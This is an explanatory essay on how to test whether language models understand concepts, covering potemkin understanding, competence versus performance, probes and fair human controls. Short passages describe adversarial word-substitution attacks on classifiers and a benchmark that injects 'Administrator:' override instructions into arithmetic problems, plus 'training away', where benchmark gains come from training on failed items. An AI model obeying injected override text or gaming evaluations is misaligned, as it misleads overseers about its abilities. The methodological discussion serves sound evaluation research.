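0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255

The first product covers correct answers that the model rejects, and the second covers incorrect answers that it rejects. After doubling, the reported rate would be 0.51, more than three times the error rate at either step.

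The keystone is also weak here. A model that guessed would get a quarter of the MMLU questions right without understanding anything.

### The missing human control

The argument depends on the claim that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure this. They write that "qualitatively" the tasks are not too hard for people, and support this with examples they selected to show mistakes people typically wouldn't make.

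Some of the examples are convincing. GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but then failed to name a possible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would work. Few people who can explain the rule would get this wrong if they took a moment to think. But chosen examples can't show how often people would fail across all 32 concepts.

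Other tasks were much harder. The conference's lay summary of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the failures as being on "simpler tasks", which hardly fits some of the exercises in game theory. One asks for a game with a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with certain probabilities and neither can gain by changing them. In this game, Player 1 has to choose the first action with a given probability p. To construct it, the model has to make Player 2's two actions equally profitable:

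p × a + (1 − p) × c = p × b + (1 − p) × d

Here a and b are Player 2's payoffs from its two actions when Player 1 takes the first action, and c and d are its payoffs when Player 1 takes the second. For p = 0.3, the payoffs a = 8, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 5 work, because either action gives Player 2 an expected payoff of 3.8. The model also has to choose Player 1's payoffs so that Player 1 is willing to choose at random.

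A student could easily define this kind of equilibrium and then fail to construct one. The calculation is an auxiliary demand, as is the requirement in some other tasks that no payoff occur twice. Such demands may explain why the models got 71% of these generation tasks wrong, compared with 16% of those on psychological biases.

The classification of Reddit posts has a different problem, because the answers are matters of judgment, such as whether somebody who suspects a secretive partner shows "naive cynicism". Three psychologists labelled each post, and the majority decided the correct answer. The paper doesn't report how often one psychologist disagreed with the other two, which would have been a rough measure of human error on this task. The models got 35% of the answers wrong, their highest error rate in classification.

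### Whether one definition is a keystone

The LessWrong post objects that people do this too, since students can pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems without much understanding. Its writer doubts that people would get 20–30% of these questions wrong, but has no data either.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes a similar difficulty in designing exams. An examiner who wants to test understanding has to find tasks that students can't solve by rote and judge whether their ability will transfer to new cases. Definitions are among the easiest answers to give by rote. If even a few people can recite the definition of a haiku but can't recognise one, the definition alone is not a keystone for people. Models that define haiku correctly and misuse the concept would then be making a mistake that people also make, so they would not have potemkin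 understanding in the formal sense.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this objection. They mention that a teacher might doubt the understanding of a student who can define the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. So they also tried larger keystones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They then counted a model as understanding the concept if it answered ten more classification questions correctly. The share of cases that met this standard rose from 0.19 when the keystone was the definition alone to 0.40 when it also included four classifications.

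The share doubled, though they call the improvement modest. Getting all ten answers right is also a demanding standard. A test-taker with an independent 85% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right about 20% of the time, and one with a 91% chance would do so about 39% of the time. Even one with a 95% chance would appear to understand only about 60% of the concepts.

### Slips and misunderstandings

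The framework doesn't allow for slips. An interpretation gives every string a fixed label, and a single wrong label makes it differ from f*. Suppose a student who knows exactly what a haiku is miscounts the syllables in one poem out of a hundred. If H includes such students, hardly any short exam can be a keystone set, because the slip may occur on a poem that isn't in the exam. If H leaves them out because a slip isn't a misunderstanding, a fair comparison has to make the same allowance for models. The study instead counts every wrong answer after a correct definition as a potemkin.

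When GPT-4o failed to produce a rhyme, it could still identify which lines had to rhyme and recognize that "soft" and "out" do not. It is hard to name any knowledge it lacked, so the error looks more like a failure to use the knowledge it had, which we would call carelessness in a person. GPT-4o may have written "sitting soft" simply because it was a probable continuation of the line.

The format of the questions may have encouraged such errors. The prompt about the triangle included an instruction to provide only a single number. A person can work out the answer silently before writing it down, but GPT-4o was built to reason in the text it writes, which this instruction prevented.

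Slips are a less plausible explanation for all of the results. An error rate of 27.5% is too high to blame on slips if the classification questions are as easy for people as Mancoridis and colleagues believe, but it is much weaker evidence about understanding if many of the questions are hard. Only human scores on the same questions could show how hard they are.

### Later models and other tasks

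The seven models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may have different error rates. Researchers have since found similar gaps on other tasks.

One of these studies, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), compared recognising a character's mental state with applying that knowledge. On SimpleToM, a theory-of-mind benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state in 99.4% of cases but answered correctly in only 27.5% when it had to apply that knowledge. The size of the gap varied with the model and the kind of question, and some interventions closed part of it. These interventions, like the sentences added to the SCALPEL stories, may have removed an obstacle or supplied part of the missing ability.

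Newer and much stronger models had trouble with an invented law of physics in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the test five times, and none of the 15 attempts passed every part. Typically, a model correctly stated that a quantity decays exponentially but then calculated the result with a formula from ordinary physics.

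For example, suppose that the invented law halves an object's speed every second. A model that halves the object's kinetic energy instead will conclude that the speed falls by only 29%, because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed. This mistake resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it. The models were among the best available in mid-2026, but requiring a model to pass every part is strict, and a physics student might also slip back into a familiar formula.

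Sometimes a fault in the test makes a model appear to fail. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests whether models can apply rules that have chains of exceptions. Earlier versions of the paper reported that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 such cases right when it was set to reason briefly. The researchers later found that none of their saved programs reproduced this result. When they repeated the test and confirmed the setting, GPT-5.4 got all 11 right. They withdrew the finding and concluded that a fault in their testing software had probably caused the four errors.

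## What failures and successes show about understanding

Both wrong and right answers can mislead, so researchers can agree about the results of an experiment and still disagree about whether the model understood the questions.

### The argument from multiplication

Ullman gives telling failures more weight than a good average. He imagines a machine that has supposedly learned to multiply. It answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, so its average is still above 99%. But a general method for multiplying would also work on large numbers, so the failure suggests that the machine only memorised the small products.

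The argument works because both explanations predict right answers to the easy questions, and only the hard question can tell them apart. How well it does so depends on how often a machine with a general method would also fail:

odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure | memorised table) / P(failure | general method)

Suppose a machine gets 213 × 261 wrong, and that it was equally likely beforehand to have a memorised table of small products or a general method. The table is certain to fail on this problem. If a machine with the method would fail 1% of the time, the odds in favour of the table rise to 100 to 1. But plenty of people who know long multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. If the machine also has to answer without any working, and would fail half the time despite having the method, the odds rise only to 2 to 1.

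Ullman also recommends starting from a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none, even in the wind. He believes, though, that a computer could in principle reproduce any human mental ability. The tendency to see minds is a good reason to distrust impressions from a chat with a model. It is a weaker reason to distrust the results of a controlled test, though it may still affect how researchers interpret them.

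### Block's conversation machine

The suspicion that a machine has merely memorised its answers is older than language models. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even if only one of them was intelligent. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

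Block argues against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. This view improves on the Turing test because it doesn't depend on a judge, who may be easy to fool. One of Block's examples is a very simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If somebody typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that the conversation with the program could be private.

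Block argues that even perfectly sensible conversation isn't enough to show intelligence. He imagines a list of all possible one-hour typed conversations in which one side comes across as an ordinary person. A machine finds a conversation on the list that begins like the current one and types the next line. It responds sensibly to everything for an hour, but it only looks up lines, so Block concludes that it isn't intelligent.

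Nobody could build this machine, because even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument survives this objection because he is asking what intelligence is and needs only a possible case. But a real model is much too small to store every conversation, so it must do something else when it answers new questions. Good behaviour can therefore still be strong evidence of intelligence, even though Block's argument shows that it isn't proof.

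Block also does not require machines to work as people do. He imagines that people meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and then discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones. He calls it "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent. He denies that his conversation machine is intelligent because it only looks things up, and a Martian that did the same would not be intelligent either.

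### Failures that hide an ability

Developmental psychologists have also long had reasons to doubt that failure shows a lack of understanding. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float without support than at one resting on a surface, as if they had expected the floating object to fall. They still drop their favourite toys, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

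In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Firestone argued that machines deserve similar care. He calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for limits unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, image-recognition programs confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

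Fair tests can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This was better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been, because the researchers had ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation. Firestone draws the same conclusion about some image-recognition programs that had to judge whether two shapes were the same. People learned one such problem from six examples, but the best program was still near chance after a million.

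The distinction between competence and performance can be used to defend language models, but Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that critics have also used it to dismiss them. These critics argue that the models copy how people use language without the competence behind it. Millière thinks this dismissal may be premature.

#### The same knowledge in two formats

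Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the format of a test matters. They used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, they used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They asked each model which sentence was more correct, and they also compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. Both methods test grammar, but asking also requires the model to understand the question. In other tests, they compared writing an answer with choosing from a set of options.

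Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. It also shrank during one model's training. A small model's failure may therefore be due more to the test's format than to a lack of knowledge.

Not all of these gaps reveal a hidden ability, however. For most of the tests, Hu and Frank calculated the gap as

gap = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[b / (1 − b)]

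where a is the accuracy with the less demanding method and b the accuracy with the more demanding one. One test used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For instance, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people would say $3. A model that guessed between the right and the tempting answer would score 50%, but it might score only 1% when it had to write its own answer. The gap would be 4.6, although the model knew nothing.

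The grammar test is better evidence because guessing is right 50% of the time with both methods. However, the effect of model size on that test was only just statistically significant. The clearest result came from predicting the last word of a passage, where Hu and Frank compared probabilities and guessing played no part.

They also stress that a test with fewer extra demands is purer, but not necessarily easier. Replacing 3 × 7 with 213 × 261 makes a multiplication test harder, while turning 3 × 7 into a story about shopping makes it a test of reading as well.

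### Anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers often ask whether a model's success is genuine but seldom ask the same about its failures. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under ideal conditions". In their view, researchers show anthropocentric bias when they ignore this capacity or recognise it only in a human form.

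One form of this bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a failure always means a missing ability. This assumption can be wrong for several reasons.

The test may make extra demands on the model. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

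A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It was given a WinoGrande sentence about somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the _ were too big". After a few repetitions it preferred "jars" for the gap, but after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model and question were the same throughout, so the early error doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the puzzle.

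A model may also fail because another process inside it interferes with a general method. Researchers trained small models to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock. Some developed a general method but did badly on new sums because memorised answers interfered with it, and they improved only when those answers faded. Ullman's argument would go wrong here, because these models contained a general method even while they were failing.

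The other form of bias is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing an ability because the model doesn't use the human method. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds numbers by a general method no person uses. They would count this as real competence at addition, but they wouldn't count a giant table of memorised sums, because the table can't handle new cases. This is close to Block's view of the Martians and the conversation machine.

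#### When an excuse goes too far

If researchers can blame any failure on an extra demand, no failure will count against a model. A dispute about letter puzzles shows the danger. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. Models did well on such puzzles but worse when the alphabet was reordered. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a program.

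Millière and Rathkopf take this reply seriously. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the new alphabet, so this may hinder them less. A sceptic could answer that anyone who grasps the pattern should be able to apply it to any alphabet. An experiment can show whether a model succeeds when it has help with counting, but whether that help removes an obstacle or supplies part of the answer depends on what analogical reasoning includes. The sentences added to the SCALPEL stories raised the same problem.

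### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the dispute about theory of mind comes from confusing two questions. One is whether a model gives the same answers as people, and the other is whether it works them out in the same way. Let A be somebody's action, and let M and M′ be the mental states that a person and a model infer from it:

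f(A) = M and f′(A) = M′

The model matches human behaviour if M = M′, and it matches the human computation if f = f′. Studies that report success mostly show that models match human answers on certain tests. Researchers who alter the stories usually want to know whether the computation is the same, so both groups could be right.

A machine can pass a test without having the ability that the test measures in people. In one test of self-recognition, a child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If the child touches its own forehead, it apparently recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be valid for children, as Ullman argued about false-belief tests.

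Hu and colleagues believe that tests should aim at the computation, but they admit that it isn't clear what it would mean for f and f′ to be the same. Multiplication illustrates the difficulty. A person who works out 213 × 261 on paper combines nine single-digit products, most of which they memorized at school, so the human method includes a small lookup table. A computer multiplies binary numbers in its circuits, which is quite a different method but just as general.

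It may therefore be more useful to test whether a model's method, humanlike or not, works for the full range of cases. Ullman's argument from multiplication requires only this test, since his machine fails for lack of a general method. Millière and Rathkopf could accept the test too.

#### Training away

A model can also improve on a test without improving its method. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". They imagine a machine that answers multiplication questions by looking up products in a table. Whenever it gets one wrong, its makers add the right answer to the table. It answers more and more questions correctly but never learns to multiply.

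The problem mainly affects models that outsiders can use only through a company's service. The company can train the model on questions it got wrong and release the updated version under the same name, and researchers may mistake the improved answers for better reasoning. Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of altered stories for a related reason, and admitted that his paper had probably made later researchers' work harder.

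Hu and colleagues say that writing new questions doesn't solve the problem, but that seems too strong for multiplication. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, so 1,000 added answers would cover only about 0.1% of them, and new random questions would immediately show that the answers came from a table. New false-belief stories are a less reliable test because they often repeat a familiar plot.

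#### The trouble with harder items

As models improve, researchers need harder questions to make them fail. Hu and colleagues warn that harder stories tend to be longer, with more characters, unfamiliar words or physical facts to consider, all of which give a model other ways to fail. Failure on a hard item may therefore not show misunderstanding, just as success on an easy one may come from memory. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, concede that failing to grasp what "transparent" implies would be poor evidence that a model lacks a theory of mind.

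A story's wording can also make the test harder. In one altered story from Shapira and colleagues' study, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label reads "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. She should believe the drive contains audio, but the word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect that someone will be confused.

A new test item doesn't have to be more complicated. Hu and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a model learns from scenes where a character crosses a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The model may then have to predict that a character will go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking around the barrier. In both scenes the character saves effort, and the second is no harder to follow than the first. Failing on the second scene would be more informative than failing on a long story with several complications.

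### Understanding in degrees

Some researchers doubt that understanding is a single thing that a model either has or lacks. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits the evidence. The first phrase is a criticism of language models as systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

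Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study which found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each handle a narrow pattern of numbers. A model like this can do more than repeat memorised answers, but it has no general method. Ullman's example leaves out this middle case. Failure on 213 × 261 would be evidence against a general method, but it wouldn't show that the machine had merely memorised the small products.

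Ability can also depend on where the information comes from. Some models could name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. But when the relevant facts were in the prompt, models could easily reverse them. It would be misleading to say simply that these models did or didn't understand that the relation works in both directions.

Saying that a model "partly understands" is vague unless researchers specify what it does and doesn't understand. Suppose two models score 80% on false-belief stories. One makes occasional errors on every kind of story, while the other fails whenever a container is transparent. The average score doesn't show this difference, so someone who thinks understanding comes in degrees has as much reason as Ullman to distrust that score. A list of the conditions under which each model succeeds and fails would be far more useful.

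### Where the readings part

#### Whether human failure excuses the model

If people who have theory of mind fail an item, a model's failure on it can't show that the model lacks it. This applies to two of Ullman's changes to the story about the cat. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) argues that critics often measure machines against an inflated idea of human ability, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. He complains that researchers examine machines' performance much more critically than humans'.

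When people also fail an item, it is no longer useful evidence against the model, but their failure doesn't show that the model has the ability. People may misread the question while the model follows a familiar script, and both will give the same wrong answer. Hu and colleagues also point out that models did significantly worse than people on the altered stories, so researchers could emphasise either that both made mistakes or that people made fewer.

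The purpose of the test also matters. If a model's mistakes could cause emotional or physical harm, its developers may reasonably want it to pass even very complicated items, including some that people fail.

#### Whether understanding must work as it does in people

Block's Martians suggest that understanding need not work the way it does in humans. Research on vision gives a more concrete reason not to assume that a mechanism sufficient for a task is the only one that works. Some scientists had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) presents a case study in which feedback might not be necessary.

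A model's similarity to people still matters when interpreting a short test, because a keystone set for people may miss misunderstandings that only a model would have. Researchers then have to test a wider range of cases. A model may understand something in an unfamiliar way, but this will be harder to establish.

#### Whether behaviour can ever suffice

Harnad (1991) observes in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that in practice everyone uses some form of the Turing test to decide whether others have minds, since nobody can experience another mind directly. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held a similar view about language. If a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, he would credit it with knowing the language as readily as he would a person, even if its mechanisms were entirely different.

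Ullman's example of the recorded greeting suggests the reply that people also consider what produces the behaviour. They know that other people have brains like their own and learned from similar experience, so the same answer can be better evidence of understanding when it comes from a child than from a model.

This background knowledge affects how much behaviour researchers need to see, and wider testing can partly make up for not having it. A model that correctly multiplies thousands of randomly chosen large numbers is very unlikely to be looking up the answers in a table. Block is right that some impossibly large table could do the same, but this is hardly a reason to doubt a particular model.

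### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for the computation directly. In one experiment described by van Duijn and colleagues, researchers gave two small language models false-belief stories and trained a simple program, called a probe, to read information from the models' internal activity. The probe could identify where a character believed an object was and, separately, where it really was. When the researchers pushed the activity in the directions the probe had found, the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks changed, including on tasks the probe had not been trained on. This suggests that the models used the information, which a correct answer alone can't show.

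Such evidence could help settle disputes about auxiliary demands. Millière and Rathkopf propose checking whether a failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from something else that interferes with them. If a model correctly tracks a character's belief but gives the wrong answer, the problem probably lies in how it uses that information.

But a probe's results need interpretation too. A powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the solution from the model. It may also find information that the model never uses. In an ordinary false-belief story, the character thinks the object is still in its first location, so a probe that seems to detect the belief may only be detecting that location, unless the researchers include stories in which the believed location and the first location differ.

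Internal evidence can also be unstable. Another study found that models' representations of characters' beliefs changed with prompt variations that should have made no difference, while their representations of the real situation were fairly stable. Most of this research uses small models because it requires access to a model's parameters, which companies seldom give outsiders.

Researchers may also look for the wrong thing. One team trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello and used a probe to recover the board position. The probe was complex enough that it might have computed the position itself. A later team found that a much simpler probe also worked, but only if it labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. If they had tried only the colours, they might have concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board.

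Firestone warns that even internal comparisons can mislead if people and machines receive different input. He also notes that behavioural experiments have done much to explain the strange errors of image-recognition programs. Hu and colleagues add that researchers still have to define theory of mind before they can decide which internal features belong to it. Qu and Gomes faced a similar limitation in their work on arithmetic, where they located Llama's wrong plans but could not show whether those plans were unreasonable.

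## How to check triviality and build a fair comparison

Most tests of understanding still rely on a model's answers, and the disputes about pronouns, kiwis and transparent bags suggest a procedure that avoids many of the problems. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can work out what people believe from what they can see. The researcher would:

1. Name the ability and the kind of perturbation. Making a bag transparent is an answer-changing alteration.
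2. State the correct answer to each version, and the reason for it, before testing any model.
3. Have people who don't know the purpose of the study check that the items are clear and the stated answers correct.
4. Give the original and altered items to a human control group under the same conditions as the model.
5. Add a control item for each auxiliary demand, such as knowing that people can see through glass.
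6. Write many phrasings of each version.
7. Run each prompt several times.
8. Compare the model's drop in accuracy with the human drop.

### The expected answer

A change of wording can preserve the meaning and still change the right answer. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore". The two words mean the same, but if the task is to say whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, the answer should change. Because the right answer depends on the task as well as the meaning, the researcher has to give a reason for the answer they count as right.

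*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) states the expected answer for each of seven kinds of change to 100 school arithmetic problems. Six kinds, including paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant sentences, should not change the answer. The seventh makes the problem impossible to answer, for instance by leaving out a necessary number, so the model should say that it can't be answered.

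Such a list lets readers challenge the doubtful cases. One of the six kinds adds an instruction that conflicts with the problem, and the strongest versions use words such as "Administrator:" and "override". All four models did badly on these items. But a person given a problem followed by an administrator's order might reasonably obey the order. Unless the test explains why the order has no authority, an answer that follows it is weak evidence about the model's arithmetic.

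Researchers who compare a model with people also need to decide which aspect of human behaviour they expect it to match. A model might be as accurate as people but make different mistakes. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends making this choice at the start, as researchers who build computer models of human thinking have learned to do.

### Asking people and measuring their answers

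Researchers can ask people whether a change matters, or measure whether it changes people's answers. Experiments with images show that the two methods can give different results.

Small changes to the pixels of a picture can make an image-recognition program misread it. In one early study, researchers altered handwritten digits so that a program classified a 4 as a 7, for instance. They concluded that people couldn't perceive the changes, because people still named the original digit. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead asked 200 people to guess which wrong digit the program had chosen for 100 such images. 89% of them matched the program's answers more often than chance would predict, so most could evidently see something in the altered pixels that pointed to the wrong digit.

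The changes weren't always subtle, since they affected up to 14% of an image's pixels. Other researchers have objected that the agreement between people and programs is weak and depends on the choice of images and the experiment's design.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much smaller changes. In one experiment, 96 people saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph that didn't show a cat, and had as long as they liked to decide which was more like a cat. Another 300 people did the same for a dog, a bird or a bottle. The researchers had altered one version to make programs more likely to label it a cat. They added the same alteration to the other version but flipped it from left to right, so that it was equally large but no longer matched the picture.

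People chose the version that should look more like the target about 6 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over all four targets. A casual observer would probably have dismissed both alterations as noise. In an ordinary test, people would have named the object in the photograph, and the researchers would have found no effect.

A change can affect people even if they don't notice it and still answer correctly. The effect on people was smaller than on the programs, though. The programs changed their answers completely, while people showed a slight preference when neither choice was obviously right. Tests with text can also include more sensitive measures, such as response time. In the study of reworded pronoun puzzles, people took longer to answer after changes that hardly seemed to matter.

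### Edits that readers rejected

With text, readers can show the opposite mismatch, saying that a change matters but giving the same answer anyway. Much of the evidence comes from studies of adversarial text, in which a program typically replaces words with supposed synonyms until a language model changes its answer.

Morris and colleagues tested two such programs on reviews. One turned "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. The programs' changes averaged 3.28 and 2.70.

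Morris and colleagues warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because readers may call texts similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. The researchers also tested a program that changes words in a text to fool a model. When they tightened its limits until readers on average roughly agreed that it preserved meaning, its success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Most of the model's apparent weakness had depended on changes that readers wouldn't have accepted.

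Searching this way makes faulty rewordings especially likely. A competent model should change its answer when the meaning changes, so a program that keeps only rewordings that change the answer will tend to collect ones that change the meaning. A researcher who tries twenty rewordings and reports the one that made a model fail has the same problem.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran a much larger check in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), with 378 people and nine programs. Participants labelled short reviews as positive or negative, seeing either the original or the altered version of each review but not both. Later they saw pairs of originals and altered versions, and rated how well the meaning had survived.

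| Reviews | Labelled correctly by people | Meaning preserved (1 = no, 4 = yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | – |
| Altered, all nine programs | 71.9% | 2.11 |
| Altered by BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| Altered by FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| Altered by Kuleshov's method | 86.8% | 2.09 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the alterations changed how people understood about 28% of the reviews. But people mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points. Without the originals as a baseline, the researchers would have attributed ordinary human error to the programs that altered the reviews.

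The last row shows why researchers need both measures. People labelled these reviews almost as accurately as the originals, although they thought much of the meaning had been lost. Such a change may be acceptable if the model only has to classify a review as positive or negative, but it may not be if the model has to identify what the reviewer disliked.

Changes written by people need checking too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words in reviews to make a model change its answer. Other readers found that only 58% of the successful attempts kept the intended sentiment. The person who writes an item knows its intended meaning, and so is poorly placed to notice when that meaning has been lost. The checks of model-written paraphrases and the audit of arithmetic distractors revealed similar faults, so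 researchers should remove rejected items before calculating scores.

### Why a small human drop proves little

Careful readers may accept an item that other people still find harder, so the next step is to test a separate group. If people get 92% of the original questions right and 90% of the altered ones, and an ordinary statistical test finds no significant difference, that result does not by itself show that the change is trivial for people.

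Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that this inference is a common mistake. A non-significant result may mean that the drop is small, or that the study was too small to detect a large one. No test can show that the drop is exactly zero, but researchers can test whether it is smaller than a limit they choose. They run two tests, one to rule out a fall in accuracy of at least that much and one to rule out a rise of at least that much. If both use the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limits.

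Suppose the researchers will tolerate a change of up to 5 points. If separate groups answer the two versions, with n independent answers in each group, the 90% interval for the drop is

0.02 ± 1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / n + 0.90 × 0.10 / n)

| Answers per group | 90% interval for the human drop (points) | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −7.4 to 11.4 | no |
| 200 | −2.7 to 6.7 | no |
| 492 | −1.0 to just under 5.0 | yes |
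| 1,000 | −0.1 to 4.1 | yes |

The drop is 2 points in every row, and none of these drops would be significant in an ordinary test. But with 50 answers per group, the interval extends about 9 points on either side, so the true drop for people might be as large as 11 points. Only the last two rows support the claim that the change is nearly trivial.

Real studies often have sample sizes closer to the top of the table. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people's accuracy was 2% lower on altered film reviews than on the originals. The paper presented this as evidence that the changes mostly preserved content and sentiment, but the test included only 100 altered reviews.

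Even 492 answers per group may not be enough. If the true drop is 2 points, the measured drop will be larger than that about half the time, and the interval will then cross the limit. For an 80% chance of keeping the interval within the limit, the researchers would need about 1,120 answers per group. The answers must also be independent. If 50 people each answer ten questions, one tired participant can affect ten answers, so the study provides less information than one with 500 people who each answer one.

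Researchers need fewer people if each person answers both versions of a question. If 5% of people get only the original right and 3% get only the altered version right, the drop is again 2 points, but about 550 people would be enough for an 80% chance of success, instead of 1,120 in each of two groups. However, people may remember their first answer or guess the purpose of the study. Giving them the two versions on different days, with other questions in between, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

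#### Choosing the limit

*Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to such methods, describes a limit that doctors use for back pain. On a 100 mm scale, 9 mm is about the smallest change that patients describe as "slightly better" rather than "equal". Test questions have no comparable limit, so researchers have to justify their choice by the conclusion they want to draw. A limit of 5 points is reasonable if the model lost 30, but if it lost only 6, a human drop of up to 5 could explain nearly all of the model's loss.

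Researchers should choose the limit before they see the results, because otherwise they can set it just above whatever drop they find. With a very large sample, a drop can be statistically significant and still be smaller than the limit. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, describes such effects as "simply too small to care about".

### Matching the conditions and the people

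A human control is only useful if people take nearly the same test as the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human abilities, recommends giving people and models the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. People should have paper if the model can write out its working, and the model's prompt should include any examples that people practise on with feedback before the test.

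Such details can create or remove a difference. In one case study, Funke and colleagues found that a reported gap between people and machines in recognising objects disappeared when they made the conditions more equal.

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes matching easier. A researcher describes an experiment once in a standard format, and the software turns the description into both a web page for people and a prompt for a model. The collection contains 258 published experiments on common-sense reasoning, many about matters such as blame, where there is no right answer. The researchers therefore measured how closely a model's average responses followed people's, using R², the square of the correlation between them.

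To check that the conversion hadn't spoiled the experiments, Wu and colleagues gave 15 of them to 521 new people. The new responses matched the original human ones with an average R² of 0.84, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62. Bad conversion or unreliable human data is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the model's lower score. The model may still have understood the questions, since a test-taker can understand a story and assign blame differently.

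#### Time, effort and pay

Some test conditions can't be made identical for people and models. People, unlike models, get bored, and they can't answer thousands of questions without losing concentration. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend a small trial run to check whether the task is clear, the pay is fair and the workload is reasonable. They also suggest varying the order of the questions and including some easy ones to catch inattentive participants.

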